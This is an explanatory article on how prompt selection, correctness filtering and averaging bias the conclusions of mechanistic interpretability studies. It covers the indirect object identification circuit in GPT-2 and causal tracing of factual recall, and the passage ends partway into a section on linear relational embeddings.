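# Prompt sampling and selection bias in mechanistic interpretability studies

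## What a mechanistic study does with its prompts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a language model's behaviour in terms of the internal parts that produce it. The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still the usual test case, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. A model's activations are the numbers these components output as the model processes a text. Researchers usually conclude a study by claiming that a particular subset of components and connections, called a circuit, carries out a particular behaviour.

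Researchers cannot test a mechanistic claim on every prompt it covers, which is its target population. They instead run the model on a prompt set, typically hundreds or thousands of short texts, and generalize from the results. This is ordinary sampling, except that the researchers usually write the sample themselves. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing from a sample to a population. The paper is mostly about whether findings in one model, such as a circuit in GPT-2, apply to other models. A footnote mentions prompts as another axis of variation that would complicate the problem.

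### One study, step by step

The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this behaviour because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple rule solves it: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

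They then wrote 15 templates, sentence frames such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a handmade list of 20 common words for places and objects. The two names could come in either order. Every filler was a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit, so prompts from the same template line up position by position and their activations can be averaged at each position. Even without varying the places and objects, the templates, name orders and names give nearly 300,000 combinations, but these cover only 15 sentence structures, or 30 if the two name orders count separately.

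A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The study scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

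Many studies now discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, on the grounds that researchers can't explain how a model finds the right answer when it doesn't find it. In the IOI study, the model got 99.3% of the prompts right, so there was almost nothing to discard.

Next, each prompt needs a counterfactual prompt, an altered version that lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues kept the template and filled it with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the prompt has no right answer.

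The pair makes activation patching possible. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual one, and records the activations. Then the model runs on the original prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the counterfactual run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component was carrying something that the answer depends on. For a component *e*, an original prompt *x* and a counterfactual *x′*, the effect is

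effect(*e*, *x*, *x′*) = (logit difference on *x* with *e* patched from *x′*) − (logit difference on *x* unpatched).

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that limits the replacement to chosen paths between components, and averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

They traced their circuit by hand. Later studies automate the search and usually look at edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, so patching every edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided most of that cost with edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt to estimate the effect of all the edges at once. The estimate for one edge on one prompt is its attribution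 score:

score = (counterfactual activation − original activation) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation).

If an activation changes by 2 between the two prompts and the slope is −0.5, EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 1. (Real activations are lists of hundreds of numbers, and the products are summed.) This is a straight-line approximation, and it can be badly wrong where the output doesn't change linearly. The slope may be near zero at the original prompt even though moving all the way to the counterfactual would change the output a lot, so an important edge can score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slopes at several blends of the two prompts (five in their experiments) before multiplying by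 the change in activation. On the six tasks they tried, its circuits matched the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's did.

The study then averages each edge's per-prompt scores over the prompt set and keeps the edges with the largest averages. In statistical terms, the sample mean estimates the expected score over the whole population of prompts, and a selection rule turns the means into a circuit (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*). Both steps lose information. An edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt has the same average as an edge that scores 1 on a fifth of the prompts and 0 on the rest. A rule that keeps 200 edges drops the 201st even if its average is almost the same as the 200th's.

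Studies select edges by different rules. The simplest rule takes the edges with the highest absolute scores, so it can include edges that push against the right answer. This can leave fragments with no path from the input to the output, so Hanna and colleagues instead worked backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connected to those already selected.

Finally the researcher checks the circuit by patching everything outside it. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's effect that survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

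faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* is usually the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is patched. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. A value of 1 is a match. Values above 1 occur when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen because the patching also removes components that work against it. Values below 0 occur when the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

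Wang and colleagues used an older version of the faithfulness measure, without the "empty" term. Their circuit of 26 attention heads scored 0.46 below the model's score of 3.56, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. Larger circuits tend to score better, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and report areas calculated from the resulting curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same measures.

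The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the 87% is a ratio of averages, and that averaging the ratios of single prompts gives substantially higher figures. For example, if the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 0.89, while the average of the ratios, 0.75 and 2, is 1.375.

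The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges each, with 100 in common, have an index of 100 / 300, or 0.33, even though each shares half its edges with the other. The index does not account for what the edges do, and Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap with a reference circuit does not guarantee faithfulness.

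### Where selection enters

Selection begins with the task definition, because researchers pick behaviours they can hope to explain. Hanna and colleagues deliberately kept to tasks simple enough for GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, lists three reasons for using IOI: a one-token answer that is easy to score, templates that vary along controlled dimensions, and an existing literature to compare with. These are good reasons, but they favour behaviours with tidy mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks because hardly anyone had studied them, and they warn that if the field keeps studying the same tasks, it may make progress only on those.

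In work on factual knowledge, the researcher also chooses relations, the types of fact that link a subject to an object. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks has 190 prompts of the form "Tirana, the capital of". A circuit found on these prompts is a circuit for getting from capitals to countries, and calling it a circuit for recalling facts requires a separate argument. Templates similarly restrict the wording. The *MIB* benchmark uses 43 templates for IOI. Its arithmetic task phrases each sum in six ways to isolate behaviour that does not depend on one phrasing.

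Requiring single-token answers excludes whole classes of prompts and sometimes whole models. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are one token long in all four of their models, which excludes many less common names. They also limited subtraction problems to those with positive results, and they left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the circuit comparison on arithmetic because those models split numbers into digits.

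Studies that filter on correctness can define it in different ways. The right name may only have to beat the wrong name, or it may have to beat every other token in the vocabulary. By the first standard, all four *MIB* models score 100% on IOI. By the second, GPT-2 small scores 92% and the far larger Llama-3.1 8B only 71%, presumably because a sentence that ends in "gave a drink to" has other sensible continuations, such as "his". The stricter filter would therefore remove nearly three in ten of Llama's prompts. The 2026 audit got 79.7% for GPT-2 small on its own IOI prompts. In a different part of the benchmark, which looks for single concepts inside a model, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model gets either the original or a counterfactual prompt wrong. Hanna and colleagues filtered one task by margin, keeping the 198 prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the right category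 words at least 0.1 more probability than the wrong ones. Prompts that fail such filters are unlikely to be a random subset, so the resulting circuit describes how the model handles easier prompts.

The choice of counterfactual has more influence than any of these on which behavior the circuit explains. Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. In IOI both versions call for a name, so components that establish that a name should come next can score zero. Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Position is the same in every prompt, so patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge stays out of the circuit. Setting the same edge to zero breaks the program, so by that test the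 edge belongs in the circuit. Both circuits are valid answers to different questions, and a reader cannot tell from the prompt set alone which question the researcher asked.

The last choice is which run and which examples to publish. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of run can change the result. The study ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings for GPT-2 small on IOI, with each setting taken from a published implementation, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, which for two circuits of 200 edges means about 15 edges in common. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short standard statement of where in the model the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers and the next most common placed it in the late layers, so a researcher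 who tried several settings and reported one could honestly have published either.

In that study, the evaluation metric mattered more than the prompts. Two randomly chosen circuits yielded different statements 73% of the time. Holding the metric fixed reduced this to 59%, while holding fixed either the prompt variant or the random seed that picks the prompts changed it by less than one percentage point. This shows that redrawing names from one generator matters little compared with the metric. But the study used only two prompt variants and five seeds, all for IOI, so it didn't test the effect of using other kinds of prompts.

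### An early warning: neuron 221

The choice of examples misled researchers before circuit studies became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and used a popular method to interpret it. They ran a large body of text through the model, collected the sentences that activated the neuron most, and looked for what those sentences had in common.

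The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, and each pattern on its own looked like a finding about the neuron. The top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset stated historical events and began with a date. Those from online novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets.

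To find out how general this was, the team used four datasets: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 passages from the question-answering set, 203,736 datapoints from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 sentences from novels. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time, which were either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of neurons), or a random draw. They knew the dataset but not which kind of set they were seeing, and two people judged every set.

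| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random draws produced fewer patterns, so the patterns were not purely imagined. But random directions produced clear patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had any special role. The patterns also changed with the text, and the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

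Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the top sentences from two datasets come from different places. Sentences close together in that space resemble one another, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction look coherent. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. Some regularities held across datasets. The team checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset. It was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is small but well above chance.

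They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it. BERT is now an old model, and the method recorded only which sentences strongly activated a neuron, without patching to test whether the neuron affected anything. Patching fixes that weakness, but a patching study still covers only the text that someone chose to feed in.

### Three questions about reach

When a study says that a circuit "generalises", it may mean any of three things, and the tests for them differ.

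One question is whether the result holds for new prompts of the same kind. To test this, the researcher draws new names and objects or sets some aside from the start. Mueller and colleagues keep a private IOI test set whose names and objects appear nowhere in the public data. Méloux and colleagues repeat the whole circuit search on resampled prompts and find circuits that only partly agree. Passing such a test means that the sample was large enough to represent the prompts its own generator produces.

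Another question is whether the result holds for new kinds of prompt: other templates, other relations, other sentence structures. More data from the same generator cannot answer this. Wang and colleagues tested it on a small scale. Their account implied that GPT-2 small identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make the right name occur twice as well. The wrong name then had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. This correct prediction on unfamiliar prompts supports the explanation. However, on the prompts that repeated the right name, some heads in the circuit also attended to its second mention, which could not happen in the original prompt set. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover this behavior.

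A good average does not show that a result holds for each individual prompt. If a model handles 70% of IOI prompts by one mechanism and 30% by another, the averaged circuit will mix the two. New prompts from the same generator will have the same 70/30 split, so the result will replicate even though it doesn't describe how the model handles any single prompt.

Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness on individual prompts and found that it was faithful on average but not on many of the prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise because the formula divides by the full model's logit difference, which may be close to zero on some prompts. The interquartile range is a better guide because it ignores these extremes, and it was still as wide as 50 percentage points.

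## Causal tracing on facts the model already gets right

Requiring a correct answer excluded almost no prompts from the IOI study. Studies of factual recall apply the same requirement, but it shapes their whole prompt set, because a language model can name the right city or country without knowing the fact.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as the Space Needle and its location, and the model should complete it with the object, Seattle.

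### Corrupt, restore, average

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in the opposite direction: it starts from a broken run and puts normal activations back to see what repairs it. It needs three kinds of run:

1. The model runs on the original prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researcher records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. The model runs again with random noise on the input numbers that represent the subject. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of those numbers, so the model usually loses the answer.
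3. The model runs on the noisy input once more, but the researcher sets one activation, at one token and one layer, back to its value from the first run. Everything after that point proceeds as usual.

The quantity of interest is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(object, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(object, noisy run).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects for one prompt. Prompts differ in length, so the grids don't line up. Meng and colleagues therefore grouped tokens by role, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt, and averaged over 1,000 prompts.

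The noise cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the model's state at layer 15 on the last subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing, so the team restored each type separately, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model has to produce its answer there.

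In a further test, they restored an early state at the last subject token but held the MLPs there at their noisy values, and the early state lost its effect. Holding attention at its noisy values did not cause the same loss. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

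They also rewrote the weights of single MLPs to make the model state false facts. The edits held up best on paraphrased prompts, and left neighbouring facts unchanged, when they targeted the middle layers at the last subject token. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that edits can also succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes fact recall through MLP layers as "empirically validated".

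The original results already contained signs that prompts differ. On each prompt, restoring some window of MLPs nearly recovered the prediction, raising the correct object's probability to 23.6% on average. The best fixed location for all prompts, a window around layer 17 at the last subject token, raised it to only 15.0%. Picking the best window after seeing each prompt's results inflates the first figure, but the best window also varies between prompts. The paper's appendix shows some of the exceptions. To predict where Madame de Montesson died, the model relied mainly on the word "Madame". In another trace, where the model guessed with low confidence that someone played the piano, no MLPs at the person's name were decisive, and the word "performing" seemed to matter most.

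### From the subject to the answer

Meng and colleagues took the prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records they built for testing edits. They let GPT-2 XL continue each template and kept the text if the model named the right object before any other capitalized word. This yielded 1,209 prompts, the set that later studies usually cite.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used those 1,209 prompts, and 1,199 for the larger GPT-J, to study how factual information reaches the model's answer. Its main method was attention knockout, which stops the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in earlier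 layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

To see what the model had stored at the last subject token, they then converted the activation there into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

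In the resulting account, early MLPs first add many attributes of the subject to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt, where attention heads pick out the attribute that matches the relation. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) supports this ordering in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, where the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the specific subject did.

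The third step did not show up on every prompt. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's answer. This happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts. It happened in MLP layers for 31.3%, including some prompts where it happened in no attention layer. Some of these prompts may not have involved recall.

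### What a correct answer can hide

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The completion may come from a stored fact about Lindgren's birthplace or from an association between Swedish-sounding names and Sweden. The prompt passes a filter for correct answers in either case.

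Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly makes it harder to distinguish recall from a shortcut. Suppose a model has stored no birthplaces and answers "Sweden" for every Swedish-sounding name, and that 90 of the 100 people with such names in a dataset were born there. The filter keeps those 90 prompts and drops the 10 that would have exposed the shortcut. The model answers every remaining prompt correctly without recalling any birthplace.

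Filtering for correct answers can also exclude prompts that belong in the study. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on stored associations with the subject from those that don't, and suggests that the first kind may follow internal processes similar to factual recall. If so, researchers can't reliably infer from a correct answer that the model used recall, or from a false one that it didn't.

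Saynova and colleagues audited the 1,209 prompts for shortcuts. To detect prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the original answer was still among the model's top ten predictions. To detect name bias, they asked the model which country or city a person's name is common in, again accepting any match in the top ten. They flagged 510 prompts: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. They also used the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a rough measure of whether the model could have memorized a fact. About 365 prompts fell below their cut-off of 1,000 views.

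The two groups overlap, as these counts from the audit show. (They cover the 1,181 prompts with a popularity score in the published breakdown.)

| Popularity of subject | Flagged for a shortcut | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

Only 478 prompts, about 40% of the original set, have a popular subject and no detected shortcut. Even these might include lucky guesses, because the audit had only one wording of each fact and so couldn't test whether the model would give the same answer to a different wording.

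A flag shows only that a shortcut was available. The name test still contains the full name, so a model that knows where Lindgren was born could well put Sweden in its top ten and trigger the flag. The 510 may therefore include many cases of genuine recall. The test may also miss some shortcuts, because it covers only people and the team found signs of similar shortcuts for other kinds of subject.

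On 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more likely, which is hard to explain if the model was recalling a fact about that subject. Eighteen of the 22 were flagged for prompt bias. One recurring pattern ended in "is affiliated with the religion of", and the model always answered "Islam". On another 37 prompts, the noise reduced the answer's probability by less than 40%. Some of these gave the answer away, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", where the next word is "hockey". Across the whole set, noise had less effect on prompts with detected prompt bias (rank correlation of −0.41).

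Letting the model write part of its own prompt caused another problem. In eight cases it produced a negated sentence, such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and then completed it with "French". The filter recorded this as a correct answer.

### Sorting prompts by how the model answers

Saynova and colleagues responded with PrISM, a recipe that applies three tests to build a separate prompt set for each way a model might arrive at its prediction.

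The first criterion is whether the model is completing a fact at all, meaning that it predicts a word of the right type, such as a place for a prompt about a birthplace. The second is whether the model is confident. A prediction passes if it is among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and counts as a guess if it appears for only one. The third is whether the prediction could come from a shortcut. To test this, the team used the prompt and name tests, a check for overlap between the subject and the answer, and popularity.

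The facts cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation and "capital of". Each relation has at least five templates, all of which put the subject first. The tests depend on what a model predicts, so each model has its own set of prompts. The table gives the number of prompts, with the number of distinct facts in brackets.

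| Scenario | Source of the prompts | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences, cut off where the next word is not a name or number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects, unstable predictions | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, stable predictions, one detected shortcut | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
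| Exact recall | Popular subjects, stable and correct predictions, no detected shortcut | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |

For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall prompts cover just 191 facts in about seven wordings each, so the sample contains far fewer facts than prompts.

Only exact recall requires a correct answer. GPT-2 XL's guesses include "Russia" for the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin. The people and places in the heuristics prompts don't exist. The team can therefore study guessing without needing the guesses to be correct, but these prompts are also not samples of the doubtful cases in CounterFact as a result.

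### What each scenario looks like inside the model

The team ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. Raw indirect effects are larger when the model starts out more confident, so they divided each one by the probability that the noise had removed:

normalized effect = (P(restored) − P(noisy)) / |P(original) − P(noisy)|.

A value of 0.5 means restoring one activation recovered half the loss. The table lists the tracing results for GPT-2 XL beside those from attention knockout, with the CounterFact figures from Geva and colleagues for comparison.

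| Prompts | Where restoring activations helped most | Drop from blocking the subject | Drop from blocking other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | Middle MLPs, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No place stood out | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |
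| CounterFact, correct answers | – | up to 60% | 35–45% |

The finding of Meng and colleagues held up well on exact recall. The peak in the middle MLPs was clear, and it was absent from generic text, where the model has no fact to retrieve. Results for the Llama 2 models were essentially the same. However, the range of prompts the finding covers changed.

Saynova and colleagues propose that, in guesswork, MLPs at the last token use both the relation and the subject to raise the probability of a plausible answer. They base this on the late peak and the low rate of attribute extraction. For the heuristics prompts, the evidence for late MLPs comes mainly from the information-flow tests, where the top token of the MLPs at the last token often matched the final prediction and blocking attention to the subject had little effect. Causal tracing alone did not single out these MLPs.

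The knockout figures for CounterFact fall between those for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study averaged over both. An even mix of 80% and 40% would give 60%, but this is only suggestive because the effects may peak in different layers and the prompts differ.

They also traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle MLPs at the last subject token. A researcher with only that average would have drawn the familiar conclusion, although the heuristics prompts and guesses, which made up 67% of the mixture, did not support it on their own.

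A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. On a recall prompt, noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10. On a guess, it lowers it from 0.08 to 0.03. Suppose the two prompts respond to restoration as follows:

| | Middle MLPs, last subject token | Late MLPs, last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall prompt, share of loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Guess, share of loss recovered | 0.10 | 0.50 |
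| Average share | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average change in probability | 0.153 | 0.038 |

The average share suggests a mechanism that uses both places about equally, which neither prompt does. The average change in probability looks like recall, because the guess's probability could fall by at most 0.05 and so barely affects the average. Normalizing removes that imbalance but leaves the hybrid profile. In the actual mixture, the peak at the last subject token was weaker after normalization, as expected if the confident recall prompts had dominated the raw average.

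The same problem occurs in the heuristics scenario. When the team separated the two main shortcuts, blocking attention to the subject clearly raised the probability of the answer on prompts with prompt bias and slightly lowered it on prompts with name bias. The overall effect for the scenario is near zero partly because these opposite effects cancel out.

The differences are also visible on single prompts, though less sharply. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from one prompt's trace. For GPT-2 XL, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall traces as heuristics. Traces therefore contain some information about how the model reached an answer, but not enough to classify individual prompts reliably.

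### How far to trust the sorting

Popularity is a weak proxy for memorization because a subject's page views in 2019 only indirectly measure how often a particular fact about it appeared in the training data. PrISM also uses the same cut-off of 1,000 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 2 13B. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall quality depends on model size and topic frequency together, and that larger models can recall rarer topics. That work concerned scholarly references, but if the pattern holds for birthplaces, a fixed cut-off will include facts that GPT-2 XL never learned and exclude facts that Llama 2 13B did learn.

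Because the names are invented, the model can't have memorized the answer, and the middle MLPs have no stored fact to retrieve. The lack of a peak there is therefore not very surprising. With a real person, a model might recall the birthplace and also use the name as a cue. The heuristics prompts can't show what happens when a model does both, as it probably does on many of the 510 flagged CounterFact prompts.

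The strict thresholds favour clear cases, so a prediction that is stable over two, three or four paraphrases counts as neither a guess nor a confident answer. The team also set aside 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL gave a confident answer about an invented subject but no filter found a reason. For example, the model gave "Nina Schopenhauer"'s field as philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Contrasts between groups separated this way are likely to be sharper than those in an ordinary prompt set.

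A more serious problem is that the main results use the prompts with the highest predicted probabilities in each scenario. When the team used low-probability prompts instead, the effects at the last token grew. Some of the difference between recall and guessing may therefore be due to differences in confidence. The team acknowledges this and leaves open whether its confidence test is too crude or models behave differently when unsure.

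GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the Llama 2 models from 2023, and all the prompts are short English sentences, so readers shouldn't apply the specific layers and percentages to current models. The objection to using correctness as evidence of recall doesn't depend on the model's age.

### Later tests of the mid-layer claim

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the correctness filter and varied the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts. Early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for attention was mixed, since cutting off those layers during tracing barely reduced the effect, but zeroing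 out their outputs confirmed the finding.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Qwen. It traced four models, some of which generate text by filling in masked words, and found the MLP site at the last subject token in all of them, with early attention making a secondary contribution in Qwen. The two studies used different models and measures. Choe and colleagues also didn't separate recall from guessing, so a different mix of the two could explain part of the disagreement.

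Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, challenge the idea that a fact has a location. They took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly, and looked for the layers that the subject must pass through for the model to give the right answer. They filled the skipped layers with activations from another subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. The paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input, and often skipped layers. For more than 80% of prompts in each model, the search also found a second working path, usually through deeper layers. Whether the model normally uses that second path is unknown.

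Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. But their results fit the original data better than this criticism suggests, because Meng and colleagues also had to restore ten MLPs at once to get a sizeable effect. The new study guards against shortcuts by requiring the replacement subject to lead to a different answer, which excludes prompts that produce the same answer for every subject. This doesn't exclude guesses based on the look of a name, so some of the paths may lead to good guesses rather than recalled facts.

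*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) filters even more strictly. It traces models that send each token through only some of their MLPs, and it requires single-token answers and a sufficient margin between the true object and a false one. The margin removes weak predictions, but a model can strongly favor an answer that it inferred from a name.

All these studies ask the model to complete a sentence, and the location of a fact may depend on that format too. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed for that combination and no other. In one model, for facts about countries'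 official languages, removing such a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%. The search favored components that served only one format, so it would tend to miss shared ones. Even so, the results held on wordings that the search had not used, so a trace of "The capital of France is" may not locate what the model uses when someone asks whether Paris is the capital.

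## Factual recall across different relations

Causal tracing studies usually average over many relations, so they pool prompts about a landmark's city with prompts about an athlete's sport. This is harmless only if a model recalls different types of fact in the same way. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) tested 47 relations separately and found that a simple linear description of recall fits some almost perfectly and fails on others.

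### Recall as a linear map

Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know how complicated the last step of recall is, in which the model picks out the requested fact from those gathered at the last subject token.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet". Let *s* be the activation at the last subject token in some middle layer. Let *o* be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, which determines the next word. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, *o* is a function of *s*, written *o* = *F*(*s*). *F* covers many layers of attention and MLPs, but near any one subject *s*₀ a straight line approximates it:

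*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀).

The Jacobian, *J*, is a grid of slopes that record how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes. In GPT-J, the study's main model, both activations have 4,096 numbers, so the grid has more than 16 million entries. Multiplying out the formula gives *Js* plus a constant, *F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀. A map of this form is called affine.

The slopes at one subject may be untypical, so the team averaged over eight subjects of the same relation. They also put the other seven, with their answers, in front of each prompt to show the model what sort of answer to give. The result is a linear relational embedding (LRE):

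*W* = mean of *J*ᵢ

*b* = mean of (*F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

LRE(*s*) = *βWs* + *b*

This works only if *F* is close to linear for the relation. Suppose, for example, that *s* and *F*(*s*) are single numbers. If *F*(*s*) = 3*s* + 1, every example has a slope of 3 and a constant of 1, and the average reproduces *F* exactly. If *F*(*s*) = *s*², examples at 1 and 3 have slopes of 2 and 6 and constants of −1 and −9, so the averaged map is 4*s* − 5. At *s* = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, and at *s* = 5 it gives 15 instead of 25.

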